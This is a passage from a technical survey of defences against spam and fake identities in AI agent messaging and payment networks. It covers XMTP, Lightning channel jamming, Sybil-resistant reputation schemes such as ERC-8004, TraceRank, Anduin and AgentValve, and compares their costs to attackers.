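An app usually pays on behalf of its users. Paying for their spam gives it some reason to restrict them, but at $5 per 100,000 messages the bill may be too small to notice. An agent running on its own server can also pay directly and send without an app's permission.

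#### Consent without an invitation

XMTP lets recipients control what reaches their main inbox. Its *Support user consent preferences to provide spam-free chats* describes three states for each contact: unknown, allowed or denied. Apps can put messages from unknown contacts in a separate list of requests, where the recipient can accept or block each sender. XMTP stores these decisions encrypted on the network, so they apply in every app the recipient uses and nobody else can read them. The network doesn't notify senders when someone blocks them.

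This protects an agent's conversations with contacts it has accepted. But as with Teodor's draft, an agent that wants to hear from strangers still has to read their requests, and a blocked spammer can return under a new identity. XMTP suggests sorting requests by whether the two parties have dealt with each other on a blockchain, which helps acquaintances more than strangers.

XMTP leaves filtering to apps because the network can't read encrypted messages and because a single filter would centralize control. Apps can compete by filtering more or less strictly, and recipients can take their consent lists with them when they switch. A popular app could still have a lot of influence. In the month after World Chat launched on 11 December 2025, XMTP (2026) counted 23.4 million chat messages, 10.7 million more than expected from earlier traffic. If most of the increase came from World Chat, its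 filter affected nearly half of those messages.

#### What the developers expected from spammers

XMTP's *Spam in the Permissionless Network* is a preliminary discussion of possible defences. It distinguishes attacks that overload the network from those that fill one person's inbox or try to trick people. The developers thought a fee could make mass phishing unprofitable but probably wouldn't deter an attacker who wrote a careful message to someone with a valuable wallet. The attacker can often see how much money the wallet contains.

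They considered a fee that would rise when many people wrote to the same inbox. That fee would apply to the inbox flood described above, whereas a congestion fee for a whole node might not. They decided against an auction because an inbox is likely to be busy only when someone is attacking it, and the attacker would probably outbid everyone else. The simulated spammer that Sreedhar and colleagues tested outbid others by putting up double the required deposit.

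Another proposal would let businesses attach a "reputation fee" to an invitation. The network would destroy the money if the recipient accepted, or return it to the sender if 30 days passed without acceptance. This is nearly the opposite of an attention bond, because senders pay for the messages that people welcome. A spammer who sent 100,000 invitations with ten cents attached to each, and was ignored by everyone, would have to lock up $10,000 for 30 days but would lose only about $41 in interest, at 5% a year. The developers said they needed to do more work on the incentives and on possible attacks.

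They also considered asking businesses to put up a stake and keeping a shared list of spammers' addresses. But they acknowledged that Sybil attacks weaken all of these signals. A business could avoid the stake, for example, by posing as thousands of individuals writing one-to-one. Tsachi Herman replied that paying a fee from an account can also reveal who is communicating. RLN was designed to avoid that problem.

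#### Who runs XMTP

For now, XMTP has an operator. XMTP described a three-phase transition, beginning with seven approved node operators in March 2026. A Security Council of XMTP Labs' leaders would choose them and could remove any that misbehaved. In the second phase, holders of a new token would elect operators from candidates approved by the council. In the third, anyone could stand for election without approval.

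XMTP's schedule for charging fees has slipped. Its *Get started with funding an app or agent to send messages* announced that fees would become compulsory on 9 December 2025. In April 2026, the developers' checklist showed one node on the main network, run by XMTP Labs, and hadn't marked the launch or the collection of fees as complete. There is therefore little evidence yet of how spammers respond to the fees.

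The planned network would make it harder to silence a sender, because every node would store all messages and a sender refused by one node could try another. During the first phase, however, all seven operators would need the same council's permission to run a node. Token elections would move that power to the largest token holders, who could still be a small group.

### Lightning: when failed payments are free

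Lightning is a network for fast Bitcoin payments. Two nodes open a channel by setting aside money that they can pass back and forth. A payment between nodes that don't share a channel travels through other nodes, each of which earns a small fee only if the payment succeeds.

While a payment is pending, every channel on its route reserves some money and one of a limited number of slots. An attacker can tie up the money or the slots by sending payments to itself and delaying them, which is called channel jamming. Bitcoin Optech's *Channel jamming attacks* describes two versions. In one, the attacker sends a large payment through 20 channels, locking up 20 times as much of other people's money as its own. In the other, it sends 483 tiny payments and fills every slot in each channel, or 9,660 slots across 20 channels. After several hours, the attacker cancels the payments and pays no fees.

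Pending payments burden a Lightning channel much as unread messages burden an agent's inbox. Postage would normally help, but an attacker on Lightning can avoid it by making the payment fail.

#### A small fee and a private score

Bitcoin Optech (2022) summarises a proposal that combines an unconditional fee with local reputation. Each node on the route would keep the fee even if the payment failed. The fee would include a flat amount for using a slot and an amount that increased with the size of the payment. For local reputation, each node would keep a record of how its neighbours' payments have gone.

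The fee works against attackers whose payments fail quickly, because they have to keep sending new ones. Suppose a node charges a thousandth of a cent per attempt, and each fake payment occupies a slot for one second. Keeping 483 slots full for a day would take almost 42 million payments and cost $417 at that node. An honest person who made ten attempts would pay a hundredth of a cent.

But an attacker who holds each payment for six hours needs only 1,932 payments a day, which would cost about two cents. Raising the fee enough to deter this attacker would make ordinary payments too expensive. The node therefore needs the reputation score to identify neighbours associated with slow payments. The fee is still needed because an attacker can stay just within the limits of good behaviour.

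In the proposed scheme, a node reserves part of each channel for payments involving neighbours with a good record. Everyone else shares the remaining slots and money, with limits on how much each can use. New nodes can therefore make payments normally, but they may have trouble during an attack. *Channel Jamming*, a guide from the payments company Spark, explains that the scores make jamming expensive because an attacker can only earn enough reputation to fill a channel by paying the channel's owner more in fees than the owner would normally have earned.

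Each node keeps its own scores and doesn't publish them. A neighbour can give a node worse service, but no company or shared list can exclude that node from the whole network. The node can also open channels with others, though this takes money and time. *SCOOP* (2025), a study of congestion attacks on payment networks, notes that reputation systems restrict new nodes at first and relax the restrictions as those nodes build a record.

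#### Results from simulated attacks

Developers invited each other to attack an early version of the scheme. *Hybrid Jamming Mitigation* describes a test network of 50 nodes in which attackers built up a good reputation and then used it to fill the protected slots. The tests also showed that an attacker further along the route could delay payments and damage the reputation of the neighbour that had sent them.

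Carla Kirk-Cohen, Clara Shikhelman and a developer called elnosh responded by having a node score the neighbour it sends a payment to instead, and limit how much room payments can take up on the channel they arrive through (Bitcoin Optech, 2025). If a neighbour repeatedly delays payments, the node stops giving it access to the protected part.

*Outgoing Reputation*, published in October 2025, reports the results of simulated attacks on the revised scheme. The amounts are in the simulation's units, and all but the smallest are rounded to the nearest million.

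| Attack | Target's normal revenue | Revenue during the attack | Attacker's payment to build reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the slots with slow payments | 0.8 million | 248 million | 247 million |
| Lock up the channel's money | 0.8 million | 3,240 million | 3,240 million |
| Attract genuine payments, then delay them | 8,406 million | 15,454 million | None |

In the first attack, the target earned nearly 300 times its normal revenue, almost all of it from the attacker. The third attacker paid nothing because it built its reputation by forwarding other people's payments. Even so, the target gained more from the extra traffic than it lost when the attacker began delaying payments.

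If an attacker blocks a chain of several nodes, only the last one earns the fees meant as compensation. Kirk-Cohen and colleagues call this an unavoidable limit of local scores, since no node can see the whole attack. The simulation helped attackers fill the unprotected slots. On the real network, they would need to open about 50 channels, or find 40 different routes, for each channel they wanted to block.

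The developers also simulated payments on a snapshot of the real network to check whether the restrictions would harm honest users. The payments averaged $10 or $100, and there was no significant change in how many failed. But an early check on a sample of 100 nodes suggested that only 60–70% could build a good reputation. The rest would have to rely on the unprotected slots, and the October post still listed honest nodes' ability to gain reputation as an open question.

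Kirk-Cohen and colleagues considered the scheme good enough to start testing it on real data. Spark reports that in 2025, one major Lightning program could pass on experimental reputation signals, another kept scores for neighbouring nodes, and a third was adding software to record decisions without enforcing them.

A competing proposal would use anonymous tokens instead of scores. Digital Money Box's *Can Antoine Riard’s Lightning Network Proposal Mitigate Channel Jamming Attacks?* describes them as electronic cash issued by a central mint. The tokens would protect users' privacy better than a permanent record tied to a node, but the mint's operator could refuse to issue them, as the issuer of an anonymous credential can.

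#### Flooding Lightning with messages

Lightning nodes can also send each other short messages without making a payment. These "onion messages" have several layers of encryption, so each node on the route knows only which neighbour sent the message and where to send it next. They resemble agent messages more than payments do, and an attacker can flood the network with them without filling any payment slots.

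According to *Onion message jamming in the Lightning Network* (2026), every Lightning program that forwards onion messages limits how many it accepts and drops the rest. A common extra defence is to forward messages only from neighbours that share a payment channel with the node. The limits protect each node from overload, but when a flood arrives through one neighbour, the node also drops most of the genuine messages from that neighbour.

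The developer t-bast proposed sending a warning back along the route when a node drops a message. Each node would then lower its message limit for the neighbour that sent it the message, moving the restriction closer to the attacker. As of April 2026, no Lightning software did this.

A simulation of a different network gives some reason to think that neighbours can contain a flood. *StarveSpam* (2025) tested how far spam transactions would spread between the nodes of a blockchain. Without filtering, they reached every node. Bitcoin's existing method, which penalizes misbehaving neighbours according to fixed rules, reduced the spread modestly. When each node instead adjusted its own reputation scores as it learned more, most spam reached only a small group of nodes. Lightning nodes would have less information, because they can't read onion messages and would have to judge their neighbours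 largely by how many each one sends.

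## Reputation in open agent markets

A Lightning node can score its neighbours because it deals with each of them repeatedly. An agent that hears from a stranger has no such record, so it must rely on others' reports, and anyone who can create identities cheaply can also create reports. Economists and computer scientists worked out the consequences for online markets more than twenty years ago. Since January 2026, the same problems have appeared in practice in a public register of AI agents.

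### Why newcomers have to be distrusted

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled a large group of players who meet in random pairs. In each round, some players leave and the same number join. Each player chooses whether to cooperate or cheat, and everyone can see the history of every name.

| | Points if the other cooperates | Points if the other cheats |
|---|---|---|
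| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the last round, so cheating is unprofitable. If a new name is free, a player can cheat, gain two points, change its name and cheat again.

Established players can prevent this by cheating each newcomer they meet, while the newcomer cooperates anyway. The newcomer gets −1 in that round and 1 in each round after it has been accepted. An established player who cheats another established player and comes back under a new name gets 2 and then −1, a total of 1. An honest player gets 1 in each of those two rounds, a total of 2. Cheating and changing names therefore doesn't benefit anyone who is likely to stay for another round.

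Dues are wasteful because a meeting between a newcomer and an established player produces one point in total instead of two. If a tenth of the players are new in each round, about 18% of meetings are of this kind, and the group loses about 9% of what full cooperation would produce. The group could avoid dues with a harsher rule, under which everyone stops cooperating for good after a single act of cheating. But then one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that when there are a few such players or mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than dues.

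In a message network, a newcomer's dues might be a deposit, a stamp or a place at the back of the queue. A recipient that can read strangers' messages with little effort may decide to tolerate some cheating instead of requiring dues. But if names are free, a network that admits every newcomer without dues also admits spammers who have just changed their names.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives, an entry fee and an anonymous certificate. The fee lets players trust newcomers at once, but it keeps out people who would gain less than the fee, such as someone who needs a plumber once. An issuer gives each person only one certificate per community, so someone who ruins the reputation attached to it can't start again there.

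An issuer of agent credentials would have to count people instead of programs. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for agents. Security researchers traced its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. Reid and colleagues add that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature but no widely trusted issuer exists.

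### How a score can resist fake identities

Dues reduce what a sender gains by abandoning a bad name. A Sybil attacker can also use its extra names to praise itself. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no useful score can resist this if it is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of links between agents and treats no agent as special.

An attacker can defeat a symmetric reputation score, which depends only on how agents are linked, by copying the whole network. It creates a fake agent, or Sybil, for every real one and links the Sybils to each other as the real agents are linked. The Sybil that copies the most trusted agent then has the same position as the original, so it must get the same score.

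A score that starts from a particular agent can resist the attack, because the attacker can't create links from that agent. Suppose a plumber's agent has to decide how far to trust two strangers, a customer called Carol and a spammer. The agents in its network have stated how much money they would risk on one another:

- The plumber would risk $6 on its supplier and $4 on its accountant.
- The supplier would risk $5 on Carol.
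- The accountant would risk $3 on Carol and, by mistake, $2 on the spammer.

If each link is a pipe whose capacity is the amount on it, the maximum flow is the most that can pass from the plumber to a stranger through all the pipes together. Carol gets $5 through the supplier and $3 through the accountant, so her score is $8. The spammer's score is $2.

The spammer now creates 100 Sybils, and each declares that it would risk $1,000 on the spammer. If the score were the sum of incoming links, the spammer would go from $2 to $100,002, while Carol stayed at $8. But the maximum flow from the plumber to the spammer is still $2, because every path to any of the spammer's identities goes through the accountant's $2 link. A set of links that separates one part of a network from another is called a cut, and the flow across it can't exceed its capacity.

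However, the spammer can also link to its Sybils, which gives each of them a score of $2. A plumber that risked $2 on each could lose $200. To keep the total loss to $2, the network has to deduct each amount from the links while that amount is at risk.

EigenTrust, a 2003 scheme for file-sharing networks, also starts from chosen peers but produces one score that everybody shares. Each peer divides its trust among the peers that have served it well, and the scores satisfy

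score = (1 − *a*) × trust passed on by other peers + *a* × share of the starting trust

Only the chosen peers have a share of the starting trust, so Sybils that nobody else trusts score zero. But an attacker that gets some trust from honest peers can recycle it. Suppose *a* is 10% and honest peers contribute a steady one unit to the attacker's score. If the attacker passes all its trust to a single Sybil, which passes it all back, the attacker's score rises from 1 to about 5.3. Recycling doesn't increase scores based on maximum flow. Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* calls fully personalised scores necessary for resisting Sybil attacks.

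### ERC-8004, a public register of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Its contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It defines three registries:

- **Identity:** each agent gets a number and a token that points to a file describing it. The file can include the address of its A2A card.
- **Reputation:** clients post ratings, each consisting of a number and optional labels such as "uptime". A rating can link to a file with proof of payment.
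- **Validation:** independent parties record checks of an agent's work, for example by repeating the job.

The owner of an identity can transfer its token to somebody else, so a spammer could buy an agent that already has good ratings.

An early draft of the standard, published by Ethereum, required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer in advance, but warned that "Sybil attacks are still possible, inflating the reputation of fake agents". The contracts now in use don't require authorisation. Anyone except an agent's owner or operators can rate it, even if they have never dealt with it. The standard leaves it to others to build better scores from the public ratings, for example by counting only certain reviewers.

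In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 identities and 155,300 ratings. They found that nobody had yet deployed the validation registry on the main networks.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Identities with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
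| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings if flagged reviewers are ignored | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the identities, or 7%, offered a service that a client could try to use. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of identities at more than 550,000 by October, but that count is a poor measure of how many agents are active.

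To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's blockchain account and flagged reviewers whose money led back to the same source. Shared funding doesn't prove an attack, since a company might fund accounts for many real customers. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, posting similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like software than like independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged ratings lowered the typical score by about nine points among agents that also had other ratings.

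The registry's own summary takes a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single rating of

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. If the registry limited ratings to 100, an attacker would need *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*) perfect ones to raise the average to *t*. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 85 would need ten to reach 90, which would cost under three cents on Base. The typical agent in the study needed only one.

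Using the median instead of the average would stop a single extreme rating from having this effect. But rated agents on Base have only 4.3 ratings on average, so five false ones, costing about 1.4 cents, could often outnumber the rest and determine the median. Xiong and colleagues therefore also recommend requiring proof of a real transaction and limiting the influence of reviewers funded from the same source. Currently, at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain have neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

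A false rating on Base costs a spammer about as much as a recipient's agent spends reading one message. The spammer pays once and can show the improved score to every recipient.

### TraceRank and the reputation of the payer

Payments are harder to fake than ratings if they go to someone other than the payer. Several proposals therefore use the public records of x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web requests. The earliest of the three described here is TraceRank, which Shi and Joo published in October 2025 in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*. It treats each payment as an endorsement whose weight depends on who paid.

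TraceRank first gives some accounts a seed score based on outside evidence, such as trading results, social media activity or membership of a known organisation. All other accounts start at zero. Each payment then counts for

log(1 + dollars paid) × *e*^(−λ × age in days)

so large payments count for more, but less than in proportion to their size, and old ones fade. An account's score is

score = its own seed + α × the average score of its payers

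where the average is weighted by these payment values and α is a number between 0 and 1. Scores depend on one another, so a computer repeats the calculation until they settle.

Shi and Joo illustrate this with an invented example. A fraudulent service promises free tokens and attracts 10,000 payments of $1, all from new accounts. A genuine background-check service has 50 experienced customers who pay $5,000 in total. The fraudulent service has more customers and revenue, but it scores zero because all its payers score zero. The genuine service gets a share of its customers' reputation and ranks higher.

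The paper doesn't report any test on real payments or the cost of an attack. An attack could apparently be very cheap, because the formula averages the payers' scores instead of adding them up. If α is 0.85, a service with 50 customers who each score 1 gets 0.85, and so does a service that has only ever had one such customer, who paid a single cent. An attacker could therefore get a score of 0.85 by selling something trivial to one reputable agent.

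The attacker could then spread that reputation to new accounts of its own. If its account pays one cent to each of 1,000 new accounts, each of them scores 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. The attacker keeps the $10, minus transaction fees. Because the score is an average, an attacker can also lower a competitor's score by paying the competitor from accounts with no reputation. If the background-check service's 50 payments were $100 each, 333 payments of $1 from new accounts would halve the score it gets from its customers.

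### Anduin and the purchases of similar buyers

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes from Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin that most x402 payments use. Its method starts from the buyer who is asking instead of from a list of reputable accounts. It finds other buyers who have paid the same sellers, then checks which other sellers those buyers have paid. It needs no ratings and no change to how agents pay.

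The researchers compared three formulas, in which each payment link has a capacity equal to the amount paid:

- **Maximum flow:** the most that can pass from the buyer to its known sellers, on to other customers of those sellers, and from them to the new seller.
- **Sum:** the same calculation for each of the other customers separately, with the results added up.
- **Amplified flow:** the maximum flow after increasing the capacity of the buyer's own links. The link to each known seller is multiplied by the number of other customers who have paid both that seller and the new one.

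Suppose the buyer has paid $4 to a data service. Another customer has paid $8 to the data service and $8 to a new seller, and a third has paid $1 to each. The maximum flow is 4, because all of it must pass through the buyer's $4 link. The sum is 5, with 4 from the first of these two customers and 1 from the second. The amplified flow is 8, because two customers have paid both sellers, which doubles the buyer's link to $8.

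An attacker can create any number of fake customers and have them pay its own fake seller, since it gets that money back. But a fake customer affects the fake seller's score only if it has also paid a seller the buyer already uses, and the attacker loses that payment. Ramji and colleagues prove that if the fake customers spend *m* dollars at those sellers, the fake seller's score can't exceed *m* under any of the three formulas. This assumes that the attacker doesn't own any of those sellers and that no honest customer has paid the fake one.

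They tested the formulas on x402 records of 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made over 157 days in 2026. The typical payment was one cent. For 813 buyers who later tried an established seller for the first time, they checked how often each formula had ranked that seller first, out of an average of 381 candidates. They also calculated the cheapest way to get a fake seller into first place, or into the top 25, for all 813 buyers.

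| Ranking method | Ranked the buyer's next seller first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Money spent by similar buyers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of similar buyers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow predicts purchases about as well as counting similar buyers, but reaching first place costs 23 times as much under amplified flow. That cost, $8,259, is a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. Maximum flow predicts poorly because many sellers reach the limit set by the buyer's own spending and tie for first place.

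The attack costs only about $10 per buyer, because a payment to a popular seller makes the fake customer look similar to everyone who uses that seller. Reaching first place for the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, costs $291. The attacker also receives whatever its fake customers buy and may be able to use or resell it.

The limit also applies to each fake seller separately, so the same fake customers could pay 25 fake sellers, and all 25 would get high scores. This would cost little more than the transaction fees. The plumber's network has the same weakness, since each of the spammer's identities scored $2.

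The test also measures what buyers chose next, which may not have served them well. It counts a payment to a fraudster the same as a payment to an honest seller. The 813 buyers were also unusual, since only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the records paid anyone again in the following 30 days.

### AgentValve and trust that runs out

AgentValve prevents identities from sharing the same trust by reserving it for each payment. The agents' trust links form a network like the plumber's, and a blockchain contract keeps track of how much of each link is free. A payment goes through in four steps:

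1. The buyer finds one or more paths of trust links to the seller, with enough free capacity for the whole payment.
2. The contract checks the paths, transfers the money and reserves that capacity on every link used.
3. If the buyer is satisfied, the contract frees the capacity and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, worth the amount of the payment.
4. If the buyer complains, the reserved capacity disappears for good. If the buyer gives neutral feedback or none before a deadline, the contract frees it without adding a link.

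The main result is a limit on what all honest agents together can lose at any moment:

money at risk ≤ total capacity of links from honest agents to the attacker's agents

In the plumber's network that total is $2, however many Sybils the spammer creates. To test the limit, Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, then added up to 10,000 Sybils behind an attacker's links. The money at risk stayed the same, whereas with a score based on everyone's feedback it grew in proportion to the number of Sybils. The simulation confirms that the design works as intended, though the comparison assumed that buyers would trust each Sybil separately.

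New sellers can get their first link from a "TrustRoot", an agent that the system assumes to be honest. A seller that pays a non-refundable $10 fee gets a link with a capacity of $10. If the seller then cheats a buyer out of $10 and the buyer complains, the seller loses the link and has only broken even.

An attacker can steal more by making honest sales first. Each one creates new trust worth the price of the sale, so a seller who has made $1,000 of honest sales may later be able to cheat those customers of up to $1,000. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the limit applies to losses at any one moment, not total losses over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the trust is restored and the attacker can use it again.

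A malicious buyer can also make false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. Limiting path length limits this damage. If a path has at most six links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest agents can destroy at most $5 of trust between them.

The limits on trust also block honest payments. Zhang and colleagues tried to route 100 payments of up to about $12 in the Ethereum network, between accounts connected by some path. Only half went through, even with up to eight paths of ten links each. Another 44% were impossible with any number of paths because the links had too little capacity. With the same settings, nearly all payments succeeded in denser artificial networks with six links per agent. A young agent market would look more like the Ethereum network.

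### From sellers to senders

All three proposals help a buyer choose a seller, but someone who receives an unsolicited message has usually bought nothing from the sender and may not want to buy anything.

An agent's good record as a seller is weak evidence that recipients want its messages. An agent might write excellent market research and also send a million people an advertisement for it. Its customers would be satisfied, but the people it bothered would not appear in the payment records. Email providers avoid this problem by basing a sender's reputation on how recipients react to its mail.

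Purchase histories may be more useful for judging buyers than sellers. A plumber contacted by an agent wants to know whether the request comes from a real customer. It probably does if the agent's owner has paid other tradespeople whom the plumber's own customers also use, and faking that record would mean spending real money at honest businesses. Anduin could be reversed to score buyers this way, but first-time customers would score zero, and everyone's payments would have to be public.

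AgentValve's accounting method could be applied directly to messages. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Ostra, that used credit between users to limit unwanted communication. If the numbers in the plumber's network stood for messages instead of dollars, the spammer could have two messages waiting for a verdict at a time. If the plumber rejected both, that would use up the accountant's link to the spammer, and none of the spammer's identities could reach the plumber or anyone else who relied on that link.

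Carol's limit would also drop, from eight messages to seven, because the plumber's link to the accountant would fall from 4 to 2. This gives the plumber some protection against a careless accountant, but it penalizes honest senders the accountant vouched for.

The same accounting could handle the iLands emails, where each sender wrote only occasionally. If iLands vouched for its agents, a recipient could give iLands a single link with room for a few messages, for all its agents to share. iLands would then have a reason to hold back the ones that recipients disliked. An agent like Tenner, with no host and no contacts, would have no link and would need to pay a deposit for its first message. A recipient who liked the message could then create a link.

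AgentValve is too expensive to use for approving messages. Approving a payment over a single link costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, or 16 to 84 times the assumed cost of reading a message. Posting a rating costs about 20 times less on Base than on Ethereum. If the same were true of AgentValve, approving a message on Base would cost 0.2 to 1 cent. Recipients could avoid most of that cost by trusting a shared server to keep the accounts.

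Any such system also needs honest reports from recipients. A sender's signature can prove that it wrote to someone, so the system could reject complaints from anyone who never got a message. But Reid and colleagues warn that language models give praise too much weight and criticism too little when they summarise what agents report about each other.

Reid and colleagues conclude that a reputation system for agents must resist Sybil attacks, and must correct the bias towards praise by rewarding negative reports and letting outsiders audit the system. They found that no deployed system met either requirement as of August 2026. The results from ERC-8004 support the finding about Sybil attacks. Reid and colleagues add that meeting both requirements would take an agreement between platforms, which no single operator can impose.

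Refundable deposits that go to the recipient would reward negative reports, though they would also tempt recipients to reject messages they liked.

### Who chooses where trust begins

A reputation score that resists Sybil attacks has to treat some agents as special. Someone has to choose those agents, and someone has to calculate the scores. The power a reputation system gives its operator depends on who does these two jobs.

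| Scheme | Who chooses the starting points | Who computes the score |
|---|---|---|
| EigenTrust | The network's designers | The peers, working together |
| ERC-8004 | Nobody, unless the reader selects reviewers | Whoever reads the ratings |
| TraceRank | The operator of the search service | The same operator |
| Anduin | Each buyer, through its past purchases | Anyone with the payment records |
| AgentValve | Whoever sets up the contract | Anyone can find paths, and the contract checks them |

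TraceRank gives its operator the most control of the three newer proposals. An account's score depends largely on which accounts the operator considers reputable, and every user sees the same ranking. A marketplace would have similar power under *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025), which proposes that agents report their experiences to a central indexer. The indexer would audit 1–5% of the reports, reduce the influence of agents that lied and publish one ranking for everyone. TraceRank uses public payments, though, so a competitor could run the same formula with its own choice of reputable accounts.

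In AgentValve, the TrustRoots matter most when a seller is new. Once a seller has satisfied customers, it has links that don't depend on a TrustRoot, and nobody can remove it from the whole network at once. A TrustRoot can't refuse an individual seller while it has room in the budget it set aside in advance. But whoever sets up the contract decides how large the budgets are, and a seller that arrives after they run out has to find another way in.

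Personalised scores don't need a powerful central computer. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents, AgentValve's software typically found a path in about 63 milliseconds. A recipient with an up-to-date copy of the network could run this kind of search itself before paying a model to read a message. Many owners will probably use a service that keeps a copy for them, and that service could secretly leave out senders. Because the records are public, a recipient can check the service's answers by asking a second service.

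*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse) argues that decentralised reputation systems face a trade-off between generality, avoiding a trusted party and resisting Sybil attacks. Anduin avoids a trusted party by giving up some generality. It can rate only sellers connected to the buyer's own purchases, so an agent that has never bought anything sees no seller ratings.

Ramji and colleagues suggest that such an agent could begin with a curated list of approved sellers. Most owners would probably keep the list that came with their software, so a few software companies could decide which sellers new agents hear about first. The agent can escape that influence fairly quickly, because a single purchase from an unlisted seller gives it a starting point of its own.

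## The cases compared on cost, openness and control

No existing or proposed defence does well on all five questions from the first section. The table gives the answers for each case, using the same illustrative prices as before.

| Case | What a sender spends | Who sets the rule | Who can exclude a sender | Newcomer cost | What a determined attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A with no login | Almost nothing | Each recipient | Each recipient | None | A quarter of a cent per 100,000 messages |
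| iLands' own limits | Tokens, partly subsidised | iLands | iLands, until the agent moves | None | The cost of moving to another host |
| Email blocklists | Nothing | List maintainers | Popular lists | None | A new address or an infected computer |
| Gmail's filter | A domain and correct settings | Google | Google, for Gmail users | Filtering that Google may not explain | A few dollars per domain |
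| Web Bot Auth | A domain and a key | Each site | Cloudflare, where sites keep its settings | Getting onto a list | A few dollars per domain |
| Hashcash | Computing per message | Each recipient | Each recipient | The same stamp as everyone | 50 cents per 100,000 messages, or nothing on stolen computers |
| Anubis | Computing per visit or week | Each site | Each site | Up to a few minutes' wait | Three processor cores for two million requests a day |
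| Attention bond | A deposit, if the recipient keeps it | Each recipient | Each recipient, or a payment company | Money to put at risk | About $9,500 per 100,000 messages |
| Bonded Sender | Fees and a bond | IronPort | IronPort, from its list only | A record of good sending | The bond, after about 55 complaints |
| Goodmail | A quarter of a cent per message | Goodmail and mail providers | Mail providers | Approval and the fee | $250 per 100,000 messages |
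| Nostr | Depends on the relay | Each relay | Each relay | A fee, a stamp or followers | The price of the cheapest relay the recipient uses |
| Waku | A returnable stake | The contract's owner | The contract's owner | The stake or a sponsor | $70 in stakes for 100,000 messages a day |
| Anonymous credentials | An identity check | The issuer | The issuer | The identity check | One phone number per credential |
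| XMTP | A small fee per message | The network's governors | Its council, through the nodes | A place in the strangers' queue | $5 per 100,000 messages |
| Lightning | Nothing if a payment fails | Each node | Each neighbour | Less room during attacks | Nothing, until nodes adopt fees and scores |
| ERC-8004 | A registration fee | Whoever reads the ratings | Whoever computes the score | No ratings | 0.27 cents per false rating on Base |
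| TraceRank | Nothing extra | The search operator | The search operator | A score of zero | One small sale to a reputable account |
| Anduin | Nothing extra | Each buyer | Each buyer | A score of zero | About $10 per buyer deceived |
| AgentValve | A fee per approval | Whoever sets up the contract | The same party, for new sellers | $10 or an introduction | About what it hopes to steal |

Defences that put little burden on newcomers usually put little burden on attackers too. The attention bond is an exception, because an agent that plumbers like to hear from loses half a cent per request, while a bulk sender loses 9.5 cents per message, 19 times as much. Hashcash can burden honest senders more than spammers, because a spammer's solver is far faster than an honest person's browser.

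### What the charge falls on

A scheme can charge per message, per identity, or per rule violation, and this choice largely determines which attackers the scheme stops.

| Charge | Bulk sender | Rich sender | Thief using others' machines | Crowd of reasonable agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each message, at a fixed price | Stops it if the price exceeds its earnings | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it if the price is computing | Removes the least profitable messages |
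| Each message, with refunds for welcome ones | Stops it and spares most honest senders | Makes it pay the recipient | Stops it once the victims' wallets are empty | Works if recipients ask for enough |
| Each identity | Helps only with a rate limit | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Has little effect |
| Each breach | Works if recipients notice quickly | Works if the penalty is large | Penalizes the victim | Has no effect, because nobody breaks a rule |

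Charging for identities deters spammers less than it appears to. A $10 stake locked up for 30 days costs a spammer only about four cents in interest, at 5% a year. Even a company with full control over sign-ups has trouble making identities expensive. In *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto*, Hearn (2014) recalls that when Gmail's abuse team began defending its sign-up page, spammers could buy a thousand accounts for about $25. Years of work roughly quadrupled the price, to $100 per thousand. Raising it further was hard because by then spammers could profitably buy phone cards in bulk to pass Google's checks.

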